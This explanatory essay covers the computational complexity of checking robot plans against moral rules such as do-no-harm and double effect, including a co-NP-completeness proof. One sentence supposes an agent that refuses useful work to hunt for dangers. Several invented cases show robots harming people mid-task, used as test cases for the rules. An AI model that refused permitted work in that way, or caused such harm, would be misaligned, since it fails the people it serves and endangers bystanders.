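# Checking long plans against moral and safety constraints, and why it is computationally hard

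## Plans, rules and the measure of difficulty

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner, which may be a program or a person, starts with a description of the world, a goal and a set of possible actions. It produces a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Researchers have mostly cared whether a plan reaches its goal and how efficiently. When machines that work near people carry out plans, it also matters whether those plans follow moral or safety rules, such as a ban on causing injury. Checking this is quick for some rules, but for others nobody knows a method that works reliably on long plans.

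### A harmful plan made of harmless steps

In an invented example, a workshop robot has to degrease a tray of metal parts overnight. Its plan has four actions: shut the window because rain is coming, switch off the extractor fan because the room is empty, fill the bath with solvent, and wash the parts. In the morning, a cleaner comes in, breathes the built-up fumes, and falls ill.

An inspector who checks each action on the list separately finds nothing to object to. People shut windows every evening, the fan is often off while the window is open, and the workshop uses the solvent daily with the air moving. The harm occurs only when the window is shut, the fan is off and the bath is full. It also comes after the robot has finished, so even someone watching the room after each action would see nobody hurt.

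The task is therefore to decide whether a plan as a whole obeys a given rule. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that judging each step separately can also wrongly rule out acceptable plans. If every action had to improve the world, nobody could make an early sacrifice that a larger later gain depends on.

### The planning task

A checker needs an exact description of what a plan's actions do. Lindner and colleagues use a tuple, $\langle V, A, s_0, s_\star \rangle$. $V$ is a finite set of variables, each with a finite list of values, and $A$ is the set of actions. A *fact* is one variable with one value, such as window = shut. A *state* gives a value to every variable, and $s_0$ is the starting state. The goal $s_\star$ usually fixes only a few variables; in the workshop it is the single fact parts = clean.

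$A$ is the set of actions. Each action has a precondition (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and effects (facts that it makes true). Washing the parts has the precondition bath = solvent and the effect parts = clean. Some effects are *conditional*, meaning they occur only if certain other facts hold at that moment. For example, a toggle switch turns the light on if it was off, and off if it was on. Conditional effects are one way an early step can change what a later step does.

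An *exogenous event* is a change that happens without the agent at a set time, provided its precondition holds, and that the agent cannot postpone. The workshop has two such events. At time 4 the solvent evaporates, with the conditional effect that air = fumes if the bath is full, the window is shut and the fan is off. At time 5 the cleaner arrives, which sets cleaner = ill if air = fumes. In the formalism, two events due at the same time must not interfere with each other.

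Finally, a function $u$ assigns a number to every fact and every action, with negative numbers for those that are morally bad. Lindner and colleagues judge a plan's consequences only by the final state, adding up the values of its facts. An injury that heals before the end is therefore not counted unless the modeler adds a variable that permanently records it.

Most of this framework comes from SAS+, an older formalism that did not include moral values. Bäckström and Nebel (1995) studied it in *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning* with factory control sequences in mind.

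### Running a plan, and finding one

Given the description, working out what a plan leads to is routine. The calculation starts with window = open, fan = on, bath = empty, parts = dirty, air = fresh and cleaner = well, then applies each action in turn, followed by any events that are due.

| Time | Action | Event | Facts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shut the window | none | window = shut |
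| 2 | switch off the fan | none | fan = off |
| 3 | fill the bath | none | bath = solvent |
| 4 | wash the parts | solvent evaporates | parts = clean, then air = fumes |
| 5 | do nothing | cleaner arrives | cleaner = ill |

The fifth row is needed because an event occurs after the last action. Lindner and colleagues pad the plan with empty actions until the latest event has occurred. A checker who stopped at the fourth row would miss that event and report that the tray was clean and the cleaner healthy.

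For each row, the simulation tests the precondition, tests the conditions on the effects, overwrites a few values, and does the same for any event. This is a fixed amount of work, and the simulation never goes back to an earlier row, so the time it takes is proportional to the length of the plan, including waiting. A computer can easily handle a plan of ten thousand steps. This holds as long as the start is fully known and every action has one definite outcome. The model must also include everything that affects the result. If the modeller forgot about evaporation, the simulation would still run without trouble but give the wrong answer.

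Checking a plan that is already written is different from finding one. Bäckström and Nebel use a cappuccino machine as their example. One valid plan has five steps: fill the filter, heat the steam, brew, steam the milk, and top the cup with foam. A wasteful nine-step plan is also valid, even though it empties the filter three times, once right after filling it. A plan that never steams the milk fails at its last step because nothing guarantees that there is foam to pour. Anyone can check all three plans by going through their steps in order, but doing so doesn't show how to find a valid plan.

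A planner has to search among sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Bäckström and Nebel also warn that for some tasks even the shortest plan is exponentially long in the size of the task's description, so writing it out takes too much time. Checking a plan in time proportional to its length is therefore practical only when the plan is reasonably short.

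### Four classes of question

Complexity theory measures how the work of answering a question grows with the size of the question. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces the idea with a salad bar. A customer who rates each of $n$ ingredients singly and takes the tasty ones needs $n$ ratings. This strategy puts sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, both excellent alone and revolting together (the same fault as in the workshop plan). A customer who insists on the best combination by tasting them all in imagination faces $2^n - 1$ salads. With 30 ingredients and one salad a second, that takes 34 years. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 billion years for the last figure, which is a slip.)

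Theorists mainly distinguish *polynomial* growth, such as $n$ or $n^3$, from anything faster. They then sort yes-or-no questions into classes. For someone checking plans, the most useful way to tell these classes apart is by the evidence that can accompany an answer.

**P** is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. These answers need no separate evidence, because anyone who doubts one can redo the calculation. For example, the question "Does this plan end with the cleaner ill?" is in P.

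**NP** is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every *yes* has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026) gives the example of a Sudoku grid, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check once completed. The standard example in theory is 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". A satisfying assignment proves a *yes*, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof for a *no*.

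Questions in **co-NP**, by contrast, have short evidence for every *no*. One example is "Does this formula fail under every assignment?", because a single satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no. Another is "Is this plan free of avoidable harm?", which Lindner and colleagues proved to be among the hardest questions in the class. A checker who rejects a plan can therefore provide a counterexample that anyone can run through a simulator, but a checker who approves one may have no short proof that it is free of avoidable harm.

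**PSPACE** is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the question of whether any plan reaches a given goal. A plan that proves the answer is yes may be exponentially long, but a computer can follow it step by step while storing only the current state, so polynomial memory is enough.

### Reductions and completeness

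Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using *reductions*. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a quick mechanical translation that turns every case of X into a case of Y whose answer immediately gives the answer to X. A fast method for Y then gives a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. To show that a new problem is hard, theorists therefore translate a known hard problem into the new one.

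Lindner and colleagues give an example using a utilitarian rule that permits a plan only if no reachable state is better than the one it ends in. To test whether the goal of any given planning task is reachable, one can add two new variables, each worth 1 point when true, and give every other fact the value 0. One new action makes the first variable true and is always available. Another makes the second variable true and has the original goal as its precondition. A plan consisting of only the first action ends with 1 point. A state with 2 points is reachable exactly when the original goal is reachable, so whoever can judge this one-step plan can also decide whether the original task has a solution.

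A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. For example, 3-SAT is NP-complete. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and the utilitarian check is too, by the translation just given, even for a plan one action long.

A reduction preserves the distinction between polynomial and worse running times, but little finer than that. Many finer estimates used to rest on the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gave the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$,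 up to a polynomial factor. He had not verified the proof but thought it safe to regard the hypothesis as false.

That running time is below every $2^{cn}$ for large enough $n$ but still far above any polynomial. The saving appears slowly: with a million variables, the factor that multiplies $n$ in the exponent is still about 0.97, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant. Fortnow noted that the algorithm gives no improvement for the travelling-salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Translating a plan check into 3-SAT could easily have the same effect. Lower bounds that older papers derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true.

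### Worst cases and unproved beliefs

Completeness describes the worst case. If a check is co-NP-complete, then no method is both fast and correct on every input if P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe. This doesn't mean that a particular plan is hard to check, since it may be short or have steps that hardly affect one another. A vendor who claims to check such a rule exactly and quickly for plans of any size deserves suspicion, but one who claims this only for plans of twenty steps does not.

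The "usual beliefs" are unproved. It has been proved that P lies inside both NP and co-NP, and that those two lie inside PSPACE, but nobody has published a proof that any two of the four differ. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists think P and NP differ. If P did equal NP, co-NP would equal P as well.

In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. The Anthropic paper states that it does not settle P versus NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that a computer had checked the proof but no human mathematician had. Fortnow argued in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result supplies no technique for ordinary computation and that P versus NP remains "far out of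 reach". But a day later Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

Settling whether P = NP may have little practical effect on checking plans. People who build checkers already assume that P ≠ NP, so a proof would only confirm their assumption. A proof that P = NP would be a shock, but it would not necessarily provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

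### One run or many

In the workshop example, checking the rule "The robot must never handle solvent" requires only reading the list of actions. Checking "Nobody may be ill at the end" requires one simulation, which shows that the plan breaks the rule. Under a third rule, roughly the do-no-harm principle, the plan must not end in a harm that leaving out some of its actions would have prevented. The table above is not enough to check this rule, because the checker has to know what would have happened with the window open, the fan running, or both.

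Those counterfactual runs need a small change to the formalism. If the robot never fills the bath, it cannot wash the parts, so the shortened plan is not executable under the ordinary definition. In these runs, Lindner and colleagues therefore skip any action whose precondition fails and continue with the next one.

In their model of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. The plan is a single pull of a lever, so there is only one alternative to compare. The workshop plan has four actions, each of which can be kept or dropped, giving 16 combinations including the full plan. A plan of forty actions has about a trillion. Each of these runs is as easy to simulate as the original. The utilitarian rule extends the comparison to every plan the agent could have followed. How hard a rule is to check therefore depends first on whether it concerns the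 one run the plan produces or many runs that did not happen.

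## What each moral or safety rule asks of a plan

Whoever writes a rule decides, often without realising it, how many runs the checker has to examine. Researchers have formalised "do no harm" in several ways, and an ordinary plan can satisfy one version while violating another.

Lindner and colleagues define six principles for judging a plan $\pi = \langle a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1} \rangle$ that ends in the state $s_n$. Their 2018 workshop paper had five, and their 2019 conference paper added one based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. *Felix Lindner Publications* also lists a 2020 journal version. A specification that cites one of these principles should name the version, because the definition of do-no-harm changed between 2018 and 2019, and the change can reverse the verdict on a plan.

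### Three test cases

Lindner and colleagues try their principles on two trolley problems. In the switch case, the lever is initially set to send the tram right, towards five people. An exogenous event moves the tram onto the selected track at time 1 and into whoever is there at time 2, so the bystander must pull the lever at time 0 to send it left, towards one person. The five people's survival is worth 5 and their death −5, while the one person's survival is worth 1 and their death −1. Pulling the lever gives a total of 4, and doing nothing gives −4.

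In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the tram's path. The outcomes have the same values as before, so the totals are again 4 and −4. This model adds only a value of −1 for the act of pushing itself, which is not counted in the total for the final state. The goal in both models is that the five survive.

The workshop plan is a useful third case because it involves no dilemma. If clean parts are worth 2, a sick cleaner −5, and everything else zero, the plan's outcome is worth −3, although the robot could have achieved 2 by leaving the window open.

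### Judging the actions or the outcome

The *deontological* principle permits a plan if and only if $u(a_i) \geq 0$ for every action $a_i$. The checker only has to read the list of actions, without simulating the plan. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) writes the rule as a logical formula, "no action in the plan is bad", so a failed check also gives the reason, such as "lying is bad".

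Pulling a lever passes this test, but pushing a man does not. The workshop plan also passes, because filling a bath is not wrong in itself. Lindner and colleagues deliberately let an action be neutral even if all its effects are bad, because a deontologist judges an act apart from its results. The rule therefore protects people only from the kinds of action that the modeller thought to mark as bad.

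The *utilitarian* principle permits a plan if and only if $u(s_n) \geq u(s')$ for every reachable state $s'$. It permits both the pull and the push, which end with a utility of 4, and forbids doing nothing, which ends with −4. "Reachable" states must include only those possible after all the timed events are over. At the start of the footbridge case, everybody is alive and the total utility is 6, so no plan could pass if that state counted. Lindner and colleagues evidently intend this narrower reading, since they count only two reachable states in each model.

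### Avoidable harm

The do-no-harm principle depends on the idea of a *sub-plan*, which is the plan with some of its actions replaced by doing nothing. A harm is a fact with negative value. The principle permits a plan if and only if every harm in its final state is also in the final state of every sub-plan. In symbols, with $s'_n$ for the final state of a sub-plan $\pi'$ and $\models$ for "the fact holds in this state":

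$$s_n \models v{=}d \ \text{ and } \ u(v{=}d) < 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad s'_n \models v{=}d \ \text{ for every sub-plan } \pi'.$$

Pulling the lever and pushing the man both fail, because in each case the one person would have lived without the action. Doing nothing always passes, because it has no actions to leave out. The size of the harms makes no difference, so pulling the lever would still fail with five thousand people on the other track.

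In their 2018 version, Lindner and colleagues delete actions, while in the 2019 version they replace them with empty ones. Suppose the bystander waits one step and pulls the lever too late, so the five die. Deleting the wait moves the pull forward to time 0 and saves them, which makes their deaths "avoidable" and the plan impermissible. Replacing actions leaves the rest of the plan at its original times, so the five die in every sub-plan and the rule permits the late pull. The 2019 wording is better because the rule is meant to test what would have happened if the agent had done less, not if it had acted sooner.

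To find out whether a plan causes harm, a checker may have to leave out several actions at once. Suppose the workshop's window is painted shut, there is no fan, and the robot fills two baths, either of which gives off enough fumes to make the cleaner ill. If the checker leaves out only one bath, the cleaner still falls ill from the other, so the checker must leave out both to discover that the robot made the cleaner ill.

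Comparing the plan with complete inaction is not enough either. Lindner and colleagues consider a plan that removes a harm present at the start and then brings it back. For example, a robot might lift a beam off a worker's trapped leg to fetch a tool from underneath, then lower it again. The worker is trapped at the end, and would also have been trapped if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot had lifted the beam without lowering it again, the worker would be free. Leaving out one action, all of them or any number in between may reveal the harm, so the definition covers every subset of the plan's actions.

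### Harm by omission

The *Asimovian* principle also forbids allowing harm through inaction. It permits a plan if and only if each harm in the final state would also result from every other sequence of actions open to the agent. A checker therefore has to consider all of those sequences, not only the plan.

In both trolley cases, this principle forbids every option. Pulling the lever causes a death that doing nothing would have avoided, and doing nothing leaves five people to die whom pulling the lever would have saved. The principle applies to each harm separately, so one avoidable harm rules out a plan even when no sequence of actions avoids every harm. A designer who adopts it needs a second rule for real dilemmas, because it forbids even doing nothing.

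Every plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the do-no-harm test. A sub-plan is one of the sequences the agent could have carried out, so if no sequence avoids a harm, no sub-plan does. The converse is false, because doing nothing in the switch case passes the do-no-harm test but fails the Asimovian one.

This argument depends on two readings that anyone writing a checker has to get right. The first is of the word "plan", which is formally defined as a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the Asimovian test compared only such sequences, pulling the lever would pass, because every sequence that saves the five kills the one. Lindner and colleagues say that it fails, so by "plan" they must mean any sequence, whether or not it reaches the goal.

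The other concerns steps that become impossible once an earlier action is missing. Taken literally, the 2019 definition leaves the state unchanged at such a step, so an event due then would not occur, and a harm could disappear merely because a step was skipped. *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a master's project that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, replaces the impossible step with the empty action, so events still occur on time.

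### Harm as a means

Many people think it is worse to use harm as a means to a goal than to cause it as a by-product. The *do-no-instrumental-harm* principle permits a plan if and only if no harm in its final state is a means to one of its goals. To test whether a fact is a means, the checker removes it from the effects of some of the plan's actions and reruns the plan. If, for any choice of those actions, the rerun ends without a goal fact that the original plan achieved, the removed fact was a means to that goal fact.

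In the switch case, deleting the one person's death still leaves the five alive, so the death is a side effect and pulling the switch is permissible. In the footbridge case, deleting "man dead on track" leaves the track clear and the tram kills the five, so the man's death is a means of saving them and the push is impermissible.

The 2018 paper explains why the test needs reruns. Under an earlier definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, one fact is a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action and a later action produces the second. Lindner and colleagues apply this definition to a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Bob's wish for tea is a precondition of serving him, and Alice gets her tea later, so his wish counts as a means to Alice's tea. But if the plan is rerun with Bob's wish deleted, the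 robot skips Bob and still serves Alice, so his wish was not needed for her to get tea.

Here, too, the checker must try every subset, as two further examples in the paper show. In one, a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object becomes visible. Both actions have the effect "room illuminated". Deleting that effect from only one action leaves the object visible, so the checker must delete it from both to find that the light was a means.

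Always deleting every occurrence doesn't work either, as the other example shows. Suppose a light is on and a robot presses its toggle switch twice. The light is on at the end. Deleting both presses still leaves it on, but deleting only one leaves it off.

A plan can pass do-no-harm and still fail this principle, even though the principle looks like a relaxation of it. Lindner and colleagues build a case in which an action makes both $p$ and a harm $h$ true. An event then achieves the goal if $p$ and $h$ are both true or both false, and makes $h$ true regardless. Leaving out the action doesn't prevent the harm, so the plan satisfies do-no-harm. But deleting only $h$ from the action's effects leaves $p$ true and $h$ false when the event occurs. The goal then fails, so $h$ counts as a means to it. The case is contrived, but it shows that a checker cannot skip one test just because a plan has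 passed the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a view on which a person may sometimes cause a merely foreseen harm in bringing about a good result, though not use that harm as a means. The formal *double-effect* principle has five conditions:

1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
2. At least one goal fact is good.
3. No goal fact is bad.
4. No harm in the final state is a means to a goal.
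5. The final state has a total value above zero.

Pulling the lever meets all five. Pushing the man fails because the act is bad and because his death is a means.

The fifth condition is much weaker than it looks, because nothing in the formal version requires the harm to be necessary. The workshop plan fails it at −3, but if clean parts were worth 6, the plan would end at 1 and pass all five conditions. The robot would then be allowed to make the cleaner ill, even though leaving the window open would clean the parts just as well.

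| Principle | What the checker inspects | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either trolley case) | Workshop plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | each action's value | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Utilitarian | all reachable end states | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | end states of all sub-plans | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
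| Asimovian | end states of all possible sequences | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | reruns with effects deleted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | actions, goal, final total, reruns with effects deleted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

(Doing nothing does not reach the goal in either trolley case, so strictly it isn't a plan. The entries apply the formulas to it anyway.)

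The deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm rows are identical for different reasons, and small changes to the model would make them differ. If the modeller gives pushing a value of 0, the deontological principle permits it. If the modeller instead splits "man dead on track" into two facts, "man on track" and "man dead", the do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits pushing, because the man's body stops the tram whether or not he dies. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the criticisms of double effect. A seemingly harmless choice of variables can therefore determine whether a checker counts a killing as a means.

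The principles conflict often enough that some researchers plan with several at once. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues start from the possibility of conflict between the theories used to evaluate an outcome.

### Where do-no-harm gives odd verdicts

Do-no-harm applies only to the final state, so it permits harm that is undone before the plan ends. A robot may knock a night watchman unconscious, work undisturbed and then revive him, unless the modeller has added a permanent record of the harm and given it a negative value.

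Benninger points out that a program searching for permissible plans cannot discard a partial plan that has done avoidable harm, because a later action may still undo the harm.

Temporary relief also breaks the rule. If a robot puts a heater beside someone who is cold and takes it away ten minutes later, that person ends up as cold as before, so the robot has broken the rule in the same way as the one that lowered the beam. Most people would object only to the beam, but the formalism gives a modeller no obvious way to treat the two cases differently.

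Harms that come in degrees are a more serious problem, because the definition can count an improvement as a harm. Suppose a patient's condition is one variable that can be well, sick or critical, and both sick and critical count as harms. A robot treats a critical patient, who improves to sick, so the final state contains the harm "condition = sick". If the treatment is removed from the plan, that fact is absent, because the patient is still critical. By the letter of the definition, the robot has caused an avoidable harm and should have left the patient alone. Replacing the variable with two true-or-false variables, "at least sick" and "critical", fixes this. The treatment then removes "critical" and leaves "at least sick" unchanged, so the plan passes. Anyone checking a do-no-harm verdict should look for harms with more than one level before trusting it.

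The most serious objection, which applies to counterfactual definitions of harm in general, is that they can miss harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose a flood at time 5 will ruin a tenant's furniture, and a robot smashes the furniture at time 2. The furniture is ruined at the end of every sub-plan, so the robot's plan passes. Philosophers of causation call this *preemption*. A permanent record that the furniture "has been ruined" doesn't help, since the flood would make that true too. The record has to include the time, for example "ruined before time 5".

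### Rules that look at one run

A checker does not need to examine sub-plans if the rule concerns only the run that actually happens. Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed two such rules for planning programs in *The First Law of Robotics*. They had considered giving the agent a full scale of better and worse states, but worried that it might then have to examine every plan to find the best one.

Their constraint *dont-disturb(C)* forbids the agent from making a condition $C$ false at any step. If $W_0$ is the starting state and $W_j$ the state after step $j$, then every instance of $C$ that holds in $W_0$ must hold in every $W_j$. The constraint does not apply to instances that are already false at the start. If the condition is that all of a user's files are protected from being read, and one is already readable, the agent need not protect it. Any collection of such constraints is therefore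 consistent, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

The weaker constraint *restore(C)* applies only to the final state, and only if the user's goal does not require $C$ to be false. A dont-disturb constraint, by contrast, overrides the user's orders. Restore constraints are for tidying up after a task. In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

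Weld and Etzioni show how a planner can enforce dont-disturb while it builds the plan. In their example, a program has to free disk space and considers deleting a file called paper.tex, under a constraint against deleting files that have no copy on tape. For each effect of a proposed action, the planner works out when that effect would violate the constraint. It then has four possible responses:

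- It can *disavow* the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. That fails here because the file exists.
- It can *confront* a conditional effect by making sure that its condition is false when the action happens. Deletion is unconditional, so this fails too.
- It can *evade* the threat by making the violation impossible, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another.

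The test for each effect takes time proportional to the number of the action's effects times the size of the constraint. The saving depends on the strong assumption that the agent is the only cause of change. In the switch case, where the tram moves by itself, even doing nothing would violate the dont-disturb formula, because five people alive at the start are dead at the end. The formula compares states, so it does not distinguish what the agent did from what happened anyway. Do-no-harm needs sub-plans to make that distinction.

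Weld and Etzioni also considered harm by inaction. They suggested adding an argument to each constraint specifying whose behaviour it covers, so that an agent could prevent violations by a particular person or by everyone. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. These objections apply equally to the Asimovian principle.

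*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a way to attribute harm to the agent without running any sub-plans. It counts a harm as caused if the harm holds in the final state and some action in the plan had it as an effect. A planner can enforce the rule with one extra variable per harm. An action that produces the harm switches the variable on, an action that removes the harm switches it off, and the plan must not end with the harm present and its variable on.

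This takes little computation, and it handles preemption, since the robot that smashes the furniture performs an action whose effect is ruined furniture. It handles delayed harm less well. Krarup and colleagues' formalism has no exogenous events, and their version of the trolley problem treats "one person will die" as a direct effect of pulling the lever. For the workshop, the modeller would have to list "the cleaner will be ill" as an effect of some action, but no single action has that effect. The cleaner becomes ill only when the window is shut, the fan is not running and the bath is full. The modeller would have to know already which combinations were dangerous, and would then have little need for a checker.

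The next table applies each rule as worded to six cases. Three of the cases include exogenous events that neither Weld and Etzioni nor Krarup and colleagues provided for.

| Case | Do-no-harm | dont-disturb | restore | Krarup and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot causes a harm, then heals it | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| The robot lifts an existing harm, then brings it back | forbidden | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
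| Two actions each produce the same lasting harm | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| The actions together set up a harm that an event completes | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| The robot does a harm that an event would have done anyway | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| The robot does nothing while an event does harm | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

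A mixture of these rules makes sense for many applications. Dont-disturb constraints can cover a few things that must never happen, even briefly, if the agent controls whether they happen. Do-no-harm can cover injuries that arise from combinations of actions and events.

### Choosing what to compare with

Every counterfactual definition needs something to compare the plan with. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses expected harm, a number that accounts for uncertain outcomes, whereas do-no-harm gives only a yes or no. Its reference action always has an expected harm of zero. One of its proofs relies on cases in which two actions have the same expected utility but one is more harmful.

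A rescue shows how that can happen even without uncertainty. Ten workers are in a burning building, and five of them will die without help. One rescue method saves three of those five and endangers nobody else. Another saves all five but kills two workers who would have escaped on their own. Eight people survive either way, so the utilitarian principle ranks the two methods equally. Do-no-harm permits only the first method, as long as the model has a separate variable for each worker. If the model has a single variable for the number of deaths, do-no-harm forbids both methods, because of the same fault that made it forbid treating the critical patient.

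Do-no-harm compares a plan only with sub-plans that do less, so it can permit harm caused by inaction. Suppose a care robot is responsible for giving a patient insulin every evening, and its plan for tonight leaves out the dose. The patient is ill at the end of the plan and of every sub-plan, so the plan passes. The Asimovian principle would forbid the plan, but would also make the robot responsible for every other harm it could have prevented.

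A modeller can get a result between the two by making the evening dose an exogenous event that happens unless the robot cancels it. A plan without the dose must then include the cancellation, and the sub-plan without the cancellation ends with a healthy patient. The robot therefore fails the check for neglecting its own duty, but not for anyone else's neglect.

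## Why checking for avoidable harm is co-NP-complete

The obvious way to apply do-no-harm is to run every sub-plan, which becomes impractical at around forty actions. Lindner and colleagues proved that the check is co-NP-complete, so even a cleverer method that avoids running every sub-plan is unlikely to be fast on every plan. They say that none of the earlier papers they review had dealt with the combinatorial side of judging a plan.

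The proof has to show that the question belongs to co-NP, and that a known hard problem translates into it.

### Evidence against a plan

Co-NP requires short evidence for every "no" answer. Here, the evidence is one harm and a list of actions to leave out, such as "cleaner = ill; leave out shutting the window" for the workshop plan. The checker simulates the full plan to confirm that the harm is in the final state, then simulates the shortened plan to confirm that it isn't. This takes two runs, however many sub-plans there are. If an event is due a million steps after the last action, the simulator can skip the steps in between because nothing changes during them.

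Lindner and colleagues describe this as an algorithm that guesses a harm and a sub-plan. In this theoretical model, the algorithm is assumed to guess correctly whenever a correct guess exists, so the model doesn't show how a real checker would find the sub-plan.

### From a formula to a plan

The other half of the proof translates any 3-SAT formula, with variables $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ and $m$ clauses of three literals each, into a planning task. The task has one true-or-false variable for each $v_i$, one variable $c_j$ for each clause, and two extra variables, $b$ and $g$. All of them start false. The goal is $g$ = true. The only harm is $b$ = false, with a value of −1, and everything else has value zero. No action has a precondition.

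| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| $V_i$, one per variable | makes $v_i$ true |
| $C_j$, one per clause | makes $c_j$ true if at least one of the clause's alternatives is true |
| $G$ | makes $g$ true, and makes $b$ true if every $c_j$ is true |
| $B$ | makes $b$ false |

The plan to check is $\langle V_1, \ldots, V_n, C_1, \ldots, C_m, G, B \rangle$. It reaches its goal, and it ends with the harm because $B$ comes last. Leaving out $V_i$ leaves $v_i$ false, so each choice of which $V$ actions to keep assigns truth values to the formula's variables.

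If the formula has a satisfying assignment, then some sub-plan avoids the harm. This sub-plan keeps $V_i$ for each variable that the assignment makes true, keeps every $C_j$ and $G$, and leaves out $B$. Every clause variable becomes true, $G$ makes $b$ true, and nothing afterwards makes $b$ false.

Now suppose that some sub-plan avoids the harm. Only $G$ can make $b$ true, so the sub-plan includes $G$, and every $c_j$ was true when $G$ ran. Only $C_j$ can make $c_j$ true, and it does so only if one of the clause's alternatives holds. The $V$ actions in the sub-plan therefore give an assignment that satisfies every clause.

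The plan is impermissible exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The plan has only $n + m + 2$ actions, and a computer can write it down quickly. A fast and exact do-no-harm checker could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT fast, along with every other problem in NP.

The construction in Lindner and colleagues' 2018 paper, and in the copy of the 2019 paper on their website, needs correcting before reuse. Both print the effect of $G$ as making $b$ *false*, so nothing ever makes $b$ true. The harm is then present in every sub-plan, and the plan is permissible whatever the formula is. Both also conclude that impermissibility is "co-NP-hard", but the argument shows that it is NP-hard. This is equivalent to *permissibility* being co-NP-hard, which is the result needed for the theorem.

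Another, smaller fault is that $C_j$ lists the same effect three times, once for each alternative, which the papers' own rules for writing actions forbid. Splitting $C_j$ into three actions, one for each alternative, fixes this and keeps the plan short.

These slips do not affect the theorem. The definition also changes between the two papers, from deleting actions to replacing them with empty ones, but this does not affect the theorem either. The construction has no timed events, so empty actions do not change the final state.

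### Seven actions and one way out

A small case shows how well a counterexample can hide. Suppose the air supply to an occupied room is off, and a robot's plan has seven actions. It turns on switch x ($V_x$) and switch y ($V_y$), tests three interlocks ($C_1$, $C_2$, $C_3$), runs the start-up routine ($G$) and shuts the air valve ($B$). The routine writes a log entry, which is the robot's goal, and turns on the air if all three interlocks have passed. The interlocks correspond to three clauses:

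- $C_1$ passes if x is off or y is on (not x or y).
- $C_2$ passes if x is on or y is off (x or not y).
- $C_3$ passes if x is off or y is off (not x or not y).

The plan ends with the air off. To find out whether that harm was avoidable, an inspector can start leaving things out.

| Actions left out | Switches x, y | Interlocks passed | Air after the routine | Air at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
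| none | on, on | 1 and 2 | off | off |
| $B$ | on, on | 1 and 2 | off | off |
| $V_x$, $B$ | off, on | 1 and 3 | off | off |
| $V_y$, $B$ | on, off | 2 and 3 | off | off |
| $V_x$, $V_y$ | off, off | all | on | off |
| $V_x$, $V_y$, $B$ | off, off | all | on | **on** |
| all seven | off, off | none | off (not run) | off |

The first two interlocks both pass only if the switches are in the same position, and the third rules out both switches being on. Both switches must therefore stay off, the tests and the routine must all run, and the valve must stay open. Exactly one of the 128 sub-plans meets these conditions.

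An inspector who leaves out each action in turn, then every pair of actions, makes 7 + 21 = 28 runs and finds no counterexample, even though the plan breaks the rule. Testing three omissions at a time would catch this plan but not others like it. If the formula consists of the clauses "not $v_1$", "not $v_2$" and so on up to "not $v_n$", the only counterexample leaves out $n + 1$ actions. So no fixed limit on the number of omissions gives an exact check.

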